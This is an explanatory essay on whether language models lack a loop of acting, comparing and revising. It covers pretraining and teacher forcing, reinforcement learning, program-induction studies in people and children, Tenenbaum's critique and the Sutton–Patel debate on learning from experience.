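# Do Language Models Lack a Loop That Learns from Attempted Action?

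## How language models learn, and what a learning loop is

A large language model is a computer system that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. It can produce answers, essays and computer code by picking a word, adding it to the passage and predicting again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models.

There is a long-running dispute about how language models learn. Critics note that people and animals learn a great deal by trying things. They form an idea of how something works, act on it, and change the idea when the result surprises them. Language models, the critics argue, learn by fitting statistical patterns in text that people wrote, and do nothing equivalent to trying things. Some opponents reply that recorded text contains enough information about the world to make trying things unnecessary. Others reply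 that current models already try, fail and correct themselves. Much of the disagreement depends on facts about how training works, and much of the rest depends on what exactly the critics are denying.

### Learning to predict text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens are whole words. Words in other languages are more often split into several tokens. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German sentence of 12 words.

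The model itself is a neural network, a very large set of small calculations that each multiply their inputs by stored numbers called weights. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, which has about 405 billion weights, on more than 15 trillion tokens. Training means changing the weights, and anything the model itself keeps from one use to the next is stored in them.

Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training. Jurafsky and Martin explain it with a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and is told the right answer after each wrong guess. In pretraining, the model does the same with an enormous body of text, and each correction changes its weights to make the right answer more likely next time.

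The size of an error has an exact definition, the next-token loss. At each position the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. For a stretch of T positions, the training procedure takes the average:

L = (1/T) × Σ −log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁ … wₜ), summed over t = 1 to T

The textbook's running example is the phrase "So long and thanks for", with a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the recorded text continues with "all", and −ln 0.08, or about 2.53, if it continues with "that". A procedure called gradient descent then calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. If this raises the probability of "that" from 0.08 to 0.12, the loss on that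 token drops to 2.12. The loss depends only on the probability of the word the writer used, so the model gets no credit for predicting a sensible alternative.

Statistical pattern learning adjusts a model's weights until its predictions match the regularities of a fixed body of data. This can leave knowledge about the world in the weights, though some critics see it as a recipe for shallow mimicry. The textbook's other examples include "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", and a model cannot keep its loss low on sentences like these without learning some arithmetic and some literary history. Experiments are needed to determine how much knowledge a model gains this way, and what kind.

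After each prediction, pretraining discards the model's choice and supplies the true text. If the model favoured "all" and the writer wrote "the", the next task is to predict what follows "So long and thanks for the". This is usually called teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin). It matters for the dispute because it means that nothing the model outputs during pretraining affects what it receives next. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) accordingly classes pretraining as behaviour cloning, the copying of recorded conduct from a static dataset.

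Developers then train the model further. In instruction tuning, they apply the same loss to example responses so that the model answers a request instead of continuing it. In preference alignment, they train it to favour responses that people or other models ranked higher. The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes its own attempts at a task and receives rewards, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two forms of RL. In the simpler form, an episode ends after the model gives one response to one prompt and gets one score. In the form they call agentic, the model takes many steps in an environment that changes with its actions and returns observations, such as the results of a search or software test.

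### Changing the weights and changing the context

Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed, but the context, which is the text the model can read while it works, still changes. A user who puts a few solved examples into the context will often get better answers to the next problem. This is called in-context learning. Jurafsky and Martin stress that it changes only the context and the activations, the temporary values that the network computes as it runs, and not the weights, so "when the conversation ends, whatever was learned has vanished". They also report that examples with wrong answers can still improve a system, which is a reason to be cautious about the word "learning" here. Such examples seem to work partly by showing the model which task and format the user wants.

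The context matters more when the model is an agent, a language model whose outputs can call other programs. The textbook reprints a run of ReAct, an early agent design in which the model alternates between reasoning, acting and reading the result. The model is asked which device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program the remote was originally made for. It finds that the program is called Front Row and searches for that name, but the search fails and returns a list of similar titles. The model notes the failure, picks "Front Row (software)" from the list, searches again and finds the answer, keyboard function keys. The failed search changed what the model did next without changing its weights. If someone asks it the same question in a new conversation, it will have no record of that search.

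However, the software around a model, its harness, can save notes, results or code and put them back into the context later. In *Sensory-Motor Control with Large Language Models via Iterative Policy Refinement*, Carvalho and Nolfi (2025) have a language model write a control strategy for an embodied agent. They try the strategy out, then prompt the model to improve it using its score and the sensory and motor data from the trial. The improvement is stored in the strategy. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a model with frozen weights predicts how proposed experiments will turn out. The system runs a few of the proposals the model rated highest and adds the real outcomes to the records the model reads, and the model's predictions get better.

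| Setting | What changes | Signal | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The weights | Probability given to the recorded next token | After every batch of text, until training stops |
| RL training | The weights | Reward for the model's own attempts | After every batch of attempts, until training stops |
| Use within one context | The context and the activations | Any text that arrives, including results of the model's own actions | Continuously, until the context ends |
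| Files or code outside the model | Saved notes, records or programs | Scores, logs and outcomes of trials | Whenever the system writes to them; the change lasts as long as the file |

### The learning loop

The capacity the critics have in mind begins with a world model, which is whatever in a learner lets it predict what will happen next, including what its own actions will cause. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) divide a world model into two parts. The hidden states are facts about the situation that the learner cannot observe directly. The transition model describes how those states change, both by themselves and in response to action.

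For example, suppose a hotel guest faces an unfamiliar shower with a single unmarked lever. The hidden states are the setting of the valve behind the tiles and the temperature of the water still in the pipe. The transition model is what the guest believes moving the lever will do. The guest works out how to use the shower in six steps, which together make up the learning loop.

1. **Propose.** The guest supposes that left means hot, as it does at home. (On one theory, program induction, a supposition like this is a small program that the mind finds and can run.)
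2. **Simulate.** Before touching anything, the guest runs the supposition forward: a quarter-turn left, a few seconds' wait, warm water. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes simulation in these terms, as building a model of a system and experimenting on the model. A mistake here costs nothing, which is useful when the real mistake is scalding water.
3. **Act.** The guest turns the lever left. The guest has chosen what to try, and the plumbing supplies the answer.
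4. **Compare.** Ten seconds later the water is still cold. The prediction was warm, so there is a gap between the two, a surprise.
5. **Revise.** Two repairs would fit. Perhaps the lever works the other way round, or perhaps the hot water has not yet come up the pipe. Waiting a minute will separate them, so the guest goes back to acting, this time with a test picked to settle the matter. The water stays cold, and the guest concludes that right means hot.
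6. **Retain.** The next morning the guest turns the lever right at once.

Some of these steps can occur without the rest. A thermostat acts and compares but never revises anything. A guest with severe amnesia could go through the first five steps every morning and still begin each day with the same wrong idea. Someone who reads the hotel's instruction card gets a correct model of the tap without acting on it.

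### Five things the claim can mean

Because the steps of the loop can occur separately, the statement that language models lack the loop is ambiguous. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) compares language models with active inference, the theory that perception and action both reduce the gap between predicted and actual sensory input. It concludes that the models fit the theory except that they "lack a tight feedback loop" between acting and perceiving the effects. Alec Tschantz replied in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, that in one sense the loop is already closed. He argued that a model reads its context and writes to it, and that anything else that writes there, such as a person typing, is its environment. The disagreement is about what counts as a loop. The statement covers at least five claims, which later sections test separately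 because the answers differ.

Language models do not act while they learn from pretraining, but they do in reinforcement learning (RL), where their own attempts generate the training data. Richard Sutton, a founder of RL and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." This is true of pretraining, because teacher forcing gives the model the next token of the existing text whatever it predicted, but it is false as a claim about all training. Pezzulo and colleagues call training like this passive, because someone other than the learner selects the data. Kulveit and colleagues add that models in use also act on the world, because people carry out their plans and publish their text. But they found in 2023 that the effects of one generation's outputs mostly did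 not feed into the training of the next, and that new generations came about once a year.

*They do not predict what the world will do in reply.* Sutton regards the next token as what the model ought to say, which differs from a forecast of how the world will respond. Zhu makes the same distinction between a policy, which gives the probability of an action given the history so far and the task, and a forward dynamics model, which predicts what follows from an action. But Zhu also points out that ordinary next-token training can teach both, depending on the text. In a log of computer commands and the machine's outputs, for example, predicting the commands trains a policy and predicting the outputs trains a forward model, with the same loss for both. The loss function alone therefore cannot support the objection, which must instead be that forecasts learned this way are unreliable. That is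 quite possible, since a plausible output may be wrong. Some developers now train models to make these forecasts directly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict the environment's next observation from the history and the agent's latest action.

*They do not revise after a surprise.* Sutton told Patel that the models "will not change because an unexpected thing has happened". Patel objected that they do change within a context, giving the example of a model that drops one approach to a mathematics problem and starts on another. Sutton did not accept this. They may have been talking about different things, since a model's weights do not change in ordinary use but its behaviour can. Patel's example is also not the best one for his side, because a model that rethinks a proof has received no new information from outside. The failed search for Front Row is closer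 to what the loop requires, though it is hard to tell from a single run whether the model corrected an idea or just tried the next item on the list.

*The revision does not last.* Patel summarizes Sutton's position as being that language models cannot learn on the job, and that some new architecture will have to supply continual learning, which happens during use and carries over to later tasks. Nobody disputes that in-context learning disappears with the context, but people disagree about whether saved files make up for it. A hotel guest who writes "right is hot" on a card by the shower will get warm water every morning, but only by reading the card. Whether the guest has learned the tap is partly a matter of definition. For models, the question can also be partly tested by checking whether good notes improve performance on new tasks as well as on repeats of old ones.

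*They have no body.* Chiara Bartolozzi, a contributor to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), argues that language grows out of a more basic intelligence, the ability to produce physical actions with concrete consequences, and that today's models lack the nested loops of sensing and moving that brains have. Pezzulo and colleagues point out that people attach language to a world model they have already built through interaction, whereas robot developers often start with a language model and attach the rest to it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish having a tangible body from being physically situated, which means interacting with some part of the universe, and they argue that language models are embodied in the second sense. A computer terminal that returns error messages might be enough if a model only needs to be situated, but if a tangible body is necessary, a model that acts, revises and remembers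 entirely inside software would still be missing something.

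## Learning by simulating possible programs and testing them

The hotel guest in the shower started with a supposition about the lever, but the six steps did not explain where suppositions come from or how firmly to hold them. Program induction, a theory from cognitive science, gives an exact answer to both questions. It treats learning as a search for the program, or explicit runnable rule, that best explains the evidence. Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT is probably its best-known proponent, and others include Brenden Lake, Joshua Rule, Steven Piantadosi and Kevin Ellis.

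### Ideas as programs

In *The Child as Hacker*, Rule, Tenenbaum and Piantadosi compare the mind's store of concepts to a programming language. The learner combines basic operations, called primitives, into larger expressions. The concept "lift", for example, could be a small program built from CAUSE, GO and UP. They favour programs over other formats because programs can express nearly everything people know how to do, including kinship systems, knots, recipes and the rules of football. In program induction, the learner has only the outputs and looks for a program that would have produced them. Researchers have modelled counting, kinship and physical reasoning this way, and Ellis, Albright and colleagues applied the method to language in *Synthesizing theories of human language with Bayesian program induction* (2022).

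The programs are often probabilistic. *Bayesian Models of Conceptual Development* (Ullman and Tenenbaum, 2020) describes a probabilistic program as one that makes random choices, so each run generates one way the world could unfold. A program for a stack of blocks might place the blocks roughly where they appear to be, apply approximate physics and simulate whether the stack falls. If it falls in 80 runs out of 100, the predicted probability of a fall is 0.8. Running such a program is one way to carry out the simulation step of the learning loop.

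Many programs will fit any set of observations. A common way to choose among them uses Bayes' rule to balance simplicity against fit:

P(program | data) ∝ 2^(−length) × P(data | program)

The left side is the posterior, how strongly the learner should believe in the program after seeing the data, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the prior, how strongly the learner should believe in the program before seeing the data. Length is the number of bits, or yes-or-no choices, needed to write the program in the learner's mental language, so each extra bit halves the prior. The last factor is the likelihood, the probability that the program would produce these data.

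### A worked example

Suppose someone is working out what a machine does to strings of letters. It has turned abc into cba, and cab into bac. "Reverse the string" and "swap the first and last letters" both explain these results, because the middle letter of a three-letter string stays put either way. Say that "reverse" takes 5 bits to write and "swap" takes 7. These lengths are invented, and real ones would depend on the mental language. Both rules predict the data equally well, so the likelihoods cancel and only the priors differ, at 1/32 for "reverse" and 1/128 for "swap". That makes the odds 4 to 1 in favor of "reverse". If there are no other candidates, "reverse" has a probability of 0.80 and "swap" has 0.20.

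A program that lists the examples seen so far is always another candidate. It fits them perfectly but would be useless on a new string. The penalty on length keeps the learner from memorizing, because if the listing program took 20 bits, it would be about 33,000 times less probable than "reverse".

The learner can now pick a string to test. Another three-letter string, such as bca, would not help, because both rules turn it into acb. The rules differ on abcd, where "reverse" gives dcba and "swap" gives dbca. Suppose the machine is slightly unreliable, so that 5% of outcomes point to the wrong rule. If dbca appears, "swap" gets a weight of 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 and "reverse" gets 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. Dividing 0.19 by the sum of the weights, 0.23, gives "swap" a probability of about 0.83.

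| Rule | Before the test | After bca gives acb | After abcd gives dbca | After abcd gives dcba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Swap first and last | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.01 |

The learner can work out the value of a test before running it. At odds of 4 to 1, the uncertainty between the rules (their entropy) is about 0.72 bits. Testing abcd removes 0.49 bits on average, and testing a three-letter string removes none. This average reduction is called expected information gain, and a learner who uses it to pick tests will choose abcd or a similar string.

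However, the calculation does not depend on who picked the string, so someone who read the abcd result in a log would update by the same amount. Choosing the string helps because the learner does not have to wait for an informative case to turn up. If the log held a thousand three-letter strings and nothing longer, the odds at the end would still be 4 to 1.

### Evidence from lists and patterns

Psychologists have used puzzles much like this one to test whether people learn rules as programs. In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 389 adults learning 100 rules that turn one list of numbers into another. On each of eleven trials per rule, a participant saw a new input list, typed a prediction and then saw the right answer. One rule turns [1, 3, 9, 7] into [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9,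 7, 7], and nearly everyone learned it within three examples. Another outputs the third, second and first elements, then the number 4, then the fifth and seventh elements. About half the participants never learned that rule, but the others usually needed only three to five examples.

Participants averaged 52% accuracy, and a random guess would almost never be right. For 54% of the rules, at least half the participants had worked out the rule within eight trials. Programming experience made little difference, with an average of 49% for people with none and 53% for people with substantial experience.

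The researchers compared these results with those of several learning systems. Their own system, MPL, searches for programs that revise other programs. It can start by memorizing the examples as a crude program, then apply operations that compress it. One operation lines up two similar rules, keeps what they share and puts a variable where they differ. From "a list starting with 1 gives 1, 1 and then the rest" and "a list starting with 3 gives 3, 3 and then the rest", it derives "a list starting with x gives x, x and then the rest". With 500,000 search steps per trial, both MPL and an older program learner called Fleet matched human performance. With 5,000 steps, Fleet fell far behind while MPL kept at least 84% of its earlier rate of acquiring rules.

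Children may do something similar. In *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data*, Pitt, Leib and colleagues (2026) tested 141 children aged 3 to 13. Most were Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon, and some were in the United States. In the first experiment, 97 children watched an adult sort coloured balls into bins and then continued the sequence. The researchers tested how well different models could predict each item in a child's response from the other items. A program-learning model predicted better than models that only count how often items follow each other in pairs or triplets, and it was the best predictor for 95 of the 97 children. In the second experiment, Tsimane' children had to make a "sibling" of a pattern using new shapes and different lengths, so they could not just copy the original. They produced one of the expected patterns exactly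 in 45% of cases and usually came close in the others.

This is good evidence that the children were not only tracking which item tends to follow which, but much weaker evidence against statistical pattern learning in general, since a language model can use everything in its context and not just the last two items. The children also ran no tests and got no feedback, and the adults in the list study got feedback but did not choose the inputs. People can apparently find program-like rules in data that somebody else selected, so the claim that people learn programs is separate from the claim that they must act to learn them.

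### Trying actions in the mind first

The Virtual Tools game comes closer to the full loop. Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019), in *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*, built it to study how people solve physical problems in a few attempts. Each level is a two-dimensional scene in which a red object has to end up in a green area. The player places one of three oddly shaped tools in the scene. Then the physics simulation starts, and the player can only watch. If the attempt fails, the player resets the level and tries again.

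Ninety-four people recruited online each attempted 14 of 20 levels. On average, they solved 81% of those levels and made 4.5 attempts per level. On one level, a player first tried to use a tool as a bridge, saw that the ball would not roll by itself and realized that it had to be launched. The player needed several more attempts to find a hooking motion that would launch the ball, and a few more to get the placement right.

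To explain this, Allen and colleagues propose a model called "Sample, Simulate, Update":

1. **Sample.** The model picks a movable object in the scene and proposes a tool position just above or below it. This reflects the assumption that a useful action has to affect something. At first it treats the three tools as equally promising.
2. **Simulate.** It runs the proposal four times in a physics engine with some randomness in the collisions. It then scores the proposal by how close the red object gets to the goal, compared with what would have happened with no tool at all.
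3. **Act.** If the average score passes a threshold, the model tries the action in the real game. If it considers more than five proposals without finding a good one, it takes the best so far.
4. **Update.** The score, whether from simulation or from the game, shifts the model's later proposals toward tools and positions that did well. Now and then it returns to the original way of sampling, to avoid getting stuck.

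The model needed about as many attempts as people did, an average of 4.24 per level compared with 4.48, and the same levels tended to be hard for both. Removing any one of sampling, simulation or updating made the model match people less closely. In a second experiment with 50 new participants and ten new levels, the model, without adjustment, again matched human performance closely, although removing the update step made no reliable difference this time. A deep reinforcement learning system trained on 4,500 generated levels did barely better than chance.

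These results support the view that people simulate before they act, but they offer no evidence that people revise their model of the world in this game. "Sample, Simulate, Update" changes its choice of actions but never its physics. Allen and colleagues also tried a version that learned the weight, friction and bounciness of objects from each attempt, and it did about as well as a version that learned nothing. The researchers would expect people to revise their physics if, for example, an object turned out to be glued down. Players mostly have no reason to do so in this game, because they already know how objects fall and collide.

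### Learning how a new game works

Players have to learn the rules of an unfamiliar video game. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) collected data from 300 people on 90 simple games, with 20 people per game. All objects appeared as plain coloured blocks, so nobody could recognize a key or a monster by its looks. Participants knew only the controls and that they should work out how each game worked.

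The researchers then built an artificial player called EMPA, whose world model is a short program in a language for describing games. The program lists the types of object, how each type moves, what happens when one type touches another, and what counts as winning or losing. With ten types of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible programs. EMPA scores them by Bayes' rule but starts by treating them all as equally likely, so it does not use the preference for short programs in the formula above.

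EMPA learns quickly partly because it picks good tests. The most informative event is usually a collision between two types of object that have not yet touched, so EMPA makes plans, sometimes long ones, just to cause such a collision. It also assumes that the same collision always has the same effect, so a single collision can teach it that red blocks are deadly. It then uses its most probable description of the game to simulate possible moves and look for a way to win.

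EMPA learned about as efficiently as people. Efficiency combined how much of a game a player completed with how few steps it took, and EMPA was within a factor of ten of human performance on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning system, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA and the median human won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN took 250,000 steps to win two and had not won the other three after a million. When the researchers replaced EMPA's planned exploration with mostly random exploration, it failed badly on the games where progress depends on a particular sequence of actions, which is the same problem the abcd test shows on a smaller scale.

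Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with DDQN needs care. DDQN starts with no knowledge of objects or goals, and it still acts at random during the first thousand steps, by which time most people have finished. EMPA starts with a language made for games of this kind, and it receives the objects, their positions and their interactions as symbols, while people have to pick them out on a screen. The gap between EMPA and DDQN therefore reflects the value of prior knowledge as well as good experiments. A language model also has a great deal of prior knowledge, from text, so we can infer little from DDQN's failures about how a language model would do.

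The same paper mentions that people learn games even faster by watching an experienced player or reading instructions than by playing alone, so acting is evidently not the only way for a person to learn a game's rules.

Some other abilities may require the learner to act. In an experiment reported in *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963), Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in darkness except for sessions in a kind of carousel. One kitten walked in a harness and pulled the other along in a basket. Both saw much the same thing, but only the walking kitten could learn how its own movements changed what it saw. The kittens that walked later put out their paws when someone lowered them toward a surface, and they avoided an apparent drop. The kittens that rode did neither, though they recovered after a couple of days of moving freely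 in the light. The experiment tested the coordination of sight and movement in a small number of animals, and the riders may also have paid less attention. It is weak evidence that a learner has to move to discover a rule like "reverse the string".

### Tenenbaum's case against relying on language

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) uses this research to question the bet that human-like intelligence will emerge from learning patterns in enough text. He holds that intelligence begins with the ability to model a changing world, infer its current state, predict the effects of one's actions, and choose actions that serve one's goals. In his view, brains have these abilities from the start, and language later extends them. He contrasts this way of "growing up" with "scaling up", in which developers give a simple learning procedure ever more data and hope that world models and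 reasoning will appear.

He argues partly from creatures that have no language. A mouse learns to move its body and handle objects with a brain about a thousand times smaller than a human one, and with no corpus of training data. Young children also reason about objects and people before they can talk. These examples show that language is not necessary for this kind of intelligence, and they make it doubtful that learning from text is the efficient route. Language might still be sufficient, because two different routes might lead to the same ability.

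The essay also gives more direct evidence on whether text is enough. Tenenbaum notes that OpenAI's o1, in December 2024, scored as well as the top 0.1% of American high school students on a hard mathematics contest but could not play tic-tac-toe successfully. A year later, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the same contest but less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders. He also cites a January 2025 study in which models trained on images as well as text could name the colours of stacked blocks in a picture but struggled to match people's judgments of whether the stack would stand. These gaps would be strange in a system with a human-like model of the world, but a weakness in one release is not strong evidence of a limit on the method.

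The blocks also illustrate what Tenenbaum thinks a world model should provide. A program that simulates blocks with approximate physics matches people's judgments about which towers will fall, with no training on that question. The same program can predict whether a bump to the table would knock off more red or yellow blocks. It needs no training for this question either, because the answer comes from running the same simulation and counting the blocks of each color that fall off.

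He does not propose to do without language models. He and his colleagues use them to translate a verbal description of a scene into a program, which then does the reasoning. In a related prototype, a language model assembles a small program for each new situation, such as a canoe race in which one rower has slept badly. So his objection is to treating a language model as the whole mind. It is also more about having a world model, and about the knowledge that learning starts from, than about acting. (Sutton's account of learning by acting, which the next section takes up, is quite different.)

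### What the program view leaves open

The most practical objection is that finding the right program takes a lot of computation. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. With 20 symbols, there are about ten trillion sequences of ten symbols. Gradient descent can improve a neural network in small steps, but a program with one wrong symbol may produce nonsense, which gives the learner little idea what to fix. In the list study, two systems that searched exhaustively did worse than most people, even though one of them took more than a billion steps per trial.

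Rule and colleagues checked whether their system, MPL, needs more search than a person could manage. The median participant answered in 14.7 seconds. A slow answer leaves time to consider perhaps 3,000 to 6,000 candidates if each takes 5 to 10 milliseconds, but only 30 to 60 if each takes half a second or more. MPL performed worse with so few steps, but it stayed within the human range even with 20. People could therefore plausibly search for programs this way, at least for short rules about lists.

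But MPL is fast because its designers supplied the right operations. It gave no correct answers on 12 of the 100 rules, all of which involve repeating a step through a list. For most of these, including reversing a list, it had no suitable operation. People reverse lists correctly well over half the time. A researcher could add an operation for reversal, but a theory that gains a new operation whenever it fails can fit almost anything. The string example has the same weakness. If the mental language contained a 3-bit word for "swap the ends", while "reverse" still took 5 bits, the odds before the test would be 4 to 1 in favour of "swap".

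Proponents have a reasonable partial reply. In the list study, nearly all the systems had equivalent primitives, so the comparison between them was mostly fair even if the primitives were generous. Ullman and Tenenbaum suggest that people evolved a starting library of programs about objects, agents, space and time. *The Child as Hacker* proposes that children improve their programs as human programmers do, by debugging, reusing parts and inventing new languages. This would explain where later primitives come from, but Rule, Tenenbaum and Piantadosi present it as largely untested hypotheses. Tenenbaum concedes in his 2026 essay that in every area where these models predict human reasoning well, scientists wrote at least part of the code.

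A close match to behaviour also does not show that brains run programs, because a different mechanism could produce the same answers. An older dispute about infants shows how hard this is to settle. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-olds could distinguish made-up syllable patterns of the form ABA and ABB, and that simple neural networks could not generalize in the same way. They concluded that such learning needs symbols. Many other models followed, and Alhama and Zuidema (2019), in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, judged the debate still unsettled. Pitt and colleagues say that children need not use the particular programs in their model, and Tenenbaum considers it an open question whether the brain works as his theory proposes.

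If the program view describes only what people compute, and not the mechanism they use, then a neural network could in principle compute the same thing. Tsividis and colleagues accept this, and say that systems with less built-in structure might reach EMPA's performance by other means. So we cannot conclude that a language model is unable to propose, simulate and revise rules just because it is a network trained on text.

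## The case that language models lack the loop

If a neural network could in principle propose and revise rules, critics have to explain what stops language models from doing so. Sutton and the proponents of active inference have the most developed explanations. Both start from how animals learn and hold that a learner has to act, but they give different reasons, some of which apply only to pretraining.

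### Sutton's stream of experience

In his September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton described an agent's life as an endless stream of sensations, actions and rewards. In his view, intelligence means changing the actions to get more reward. The agent's knowledge is about which events in the stream follow which, and what will happen if it takes a particular action. The agent can therefore check its knowledge against what comes next for as long as it lives. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will surpass people by learning mostly in this way.

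Sutton's agent has four parts. Perception turns raw sensations into an estimate of the current situation. A policy picks the action. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come, and a transition model predicts what each action will lead to.

The value function learns by temporal difference learning, one of Sutton's own inventions. After each step the agent calculates how much better or worse things look than it had estimated:

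δ = r + V(new situation) − V(old situation)

Here r is the reward just received and V is the value function. Many versions also count distant rewards slightly less. Sutton's example is chess, where the only reward comes at the end of the game. Suppose a win is worth 1, and V rises from 0.50 to 0.62 when the agent takes a piece. No reward has arrived, so r is 0 and δ is 0.12. The positive δ makes the agent more likely to choose such a move again. Sutton thinks a company founder, who may wait ten years for the money, learns from signs of progress in the same way.

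The transition model learns from everything the agent senses, and reward is only a small part of that. The agent does something, sees what happens and corrects its prediction. Patel had worried that reward carries too little information to teach a new employee about the clients and the company. Sutton replied that most of that knowledge comes from sensations other than reward.

Sutton holds that a belief counts as knowledge only if something can show it to be right or wrong. In the stream, reward shows whether an action was good, and the next sensation shows whether a prediction was correct. He argues that recorded text provides neither, because it shows only what people said in various situations. He says a language model mimics people who have a model of the world, so it predicts what they would say rather than what will happen.

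Patel proposed that pretraining gives a model a good prior, a stock of reasonable first guesses, which developers can then improve with RL. Sutton answered that a prior has to be a guess about something, and that without a goal there is no right thing to say and so nothing to guess about.

This answer doesn't hold for a model that later goes through RL. A network that copies human Go moves has no goal of winning, but once somebody starts scoring its games, the copied moves become guesses about how to win, and most of them are good. Google DeepMind's original Go program, AlphaGo, started from human games in this way. Sutton's better reply is that its successor, AlphaZero, used no human games and was stronger. This shows that human data is unnecessary where a program can easily play millions of games against itself. It is much weaker evidence about running a company, where a system without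 good first guesses might never receive a reward to learn from.

### Patel's objections and Sutton's replies

Patel pointed out that anyone can ask a language model what a user is likely to say next. Sutton accepted that the model would answer well, but denied that it had a prediction "in the substantive sense", because nothing in the model changes if the user says something else. This shows that the model doesn't revise itself, but it doesn't show that the model makes no predictions. A printed weather forecast is a prediction, and rain can prove it wrong, even though nothing in the newspaper changes when it rains.

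Patel then raised reinforcement learning and asked why a language model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad should not be said to have the goal of solving problems. Sutton agreed that in mathematics a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he considered mathematics a special case, because working out the consequences of assumptions is like planning with known rules, whereas an agent has to learn what its actions do in the physical world. His concession implies that whether a model has a goal depends on its training, not on the kind of model it is. Software falls between mathematics and the physical world, because tests give a definite result but a program also interacts with users and networks whose behaviour nobody can deduce.

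The two men argued about whether children imitate. Sutton said that an infant may want to make the same sound as its mother, but nobody gives it examples of the muscle movements that would produce the sound. Khurram Javed, his former student, went further in a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, saying that if he moved his tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does, a different sound would come out. This is a good argument about bodies, but it does not apply to language models, because their actions are tokens and text is full of examples of tokens. A log of someone typing commands, for example, shows exactly what to type.

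Patel also cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that hunting seals in the Arctic takes too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called such copying a small addition to prediction and trial and error. They were partly trying to explain different things. Sutton thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel wants to know what lets people, unlike squirrels, reach the moon.

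Finally, Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and add learning from experience. Sutton said that starting from human knowledge does not have to be bad in principle, but that in practice it always has been, because researchers get attached to it and lose to methods that make better use of growing computing power. He had described this pattern in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", and he admitted that he was speculating about its cause. Here Sutton is generalizing from the history of AI. That may well be a good bet, but he does not identify anything that a language model cannot do.

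In a follow-up essay, *Thoughts on Sutton* (2025), Patel argued that imitation is a form of RL with episodes one token long. The model guesses a token and receives reward in proportion to how well it guessed. However, teacher forcing gives the model the actual text as its next input, whatever it guessed, so these episodes leave out the effect of an action on what the agent meets next, which Sutton cares about most. Patel also grants that this kind of reward teaches only what a human was likely to say.

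### A world too big for any fixed model

The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported in May that Sutton still regards large-scale pretraining as a "dead end" for superintelligence. He and Javed have since launched Oak Lab, a Toronto company, to build agents that learn from their own experience. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton also argued in June that generative AI imitates well but cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs.

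Their main argument that learning should never stop is the big world hypothesis, which Javed presented at the University of Alberta in March 2023. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) summarizes it as the claim that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this is obvious, because the world contains many other agents. Javed added that two of the largest AI systems could not model each other. Every agent therefore has to rely on approximations, and an approximation that suits one part of the world will suit others badly. Each agent meets only its own part, with its particular clients or worn motors, so it should keep adjusting to wherever it is.

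If the big world hypothesis is right, a bigger model would still have this problem. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes a setting in which the agent is part of the environment, so it remains limited however large its capacity.

Sonya Huang, one of the podcast's hosts, suggested that developers could generate as much artificial training data as they liked. Javed replied that people still have to decide which data are good. To train a drone that navigates by echolocation, for example, someone would first have to work out what the data should look like. Huang then mentioned self-driving car companies that train mainly in simulation. Javed assumed that their engineers had repeatedly found and fixed gaps between the simulator and real roads. If so, the learning loop was present, but people did the comparing and revising for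 the car.

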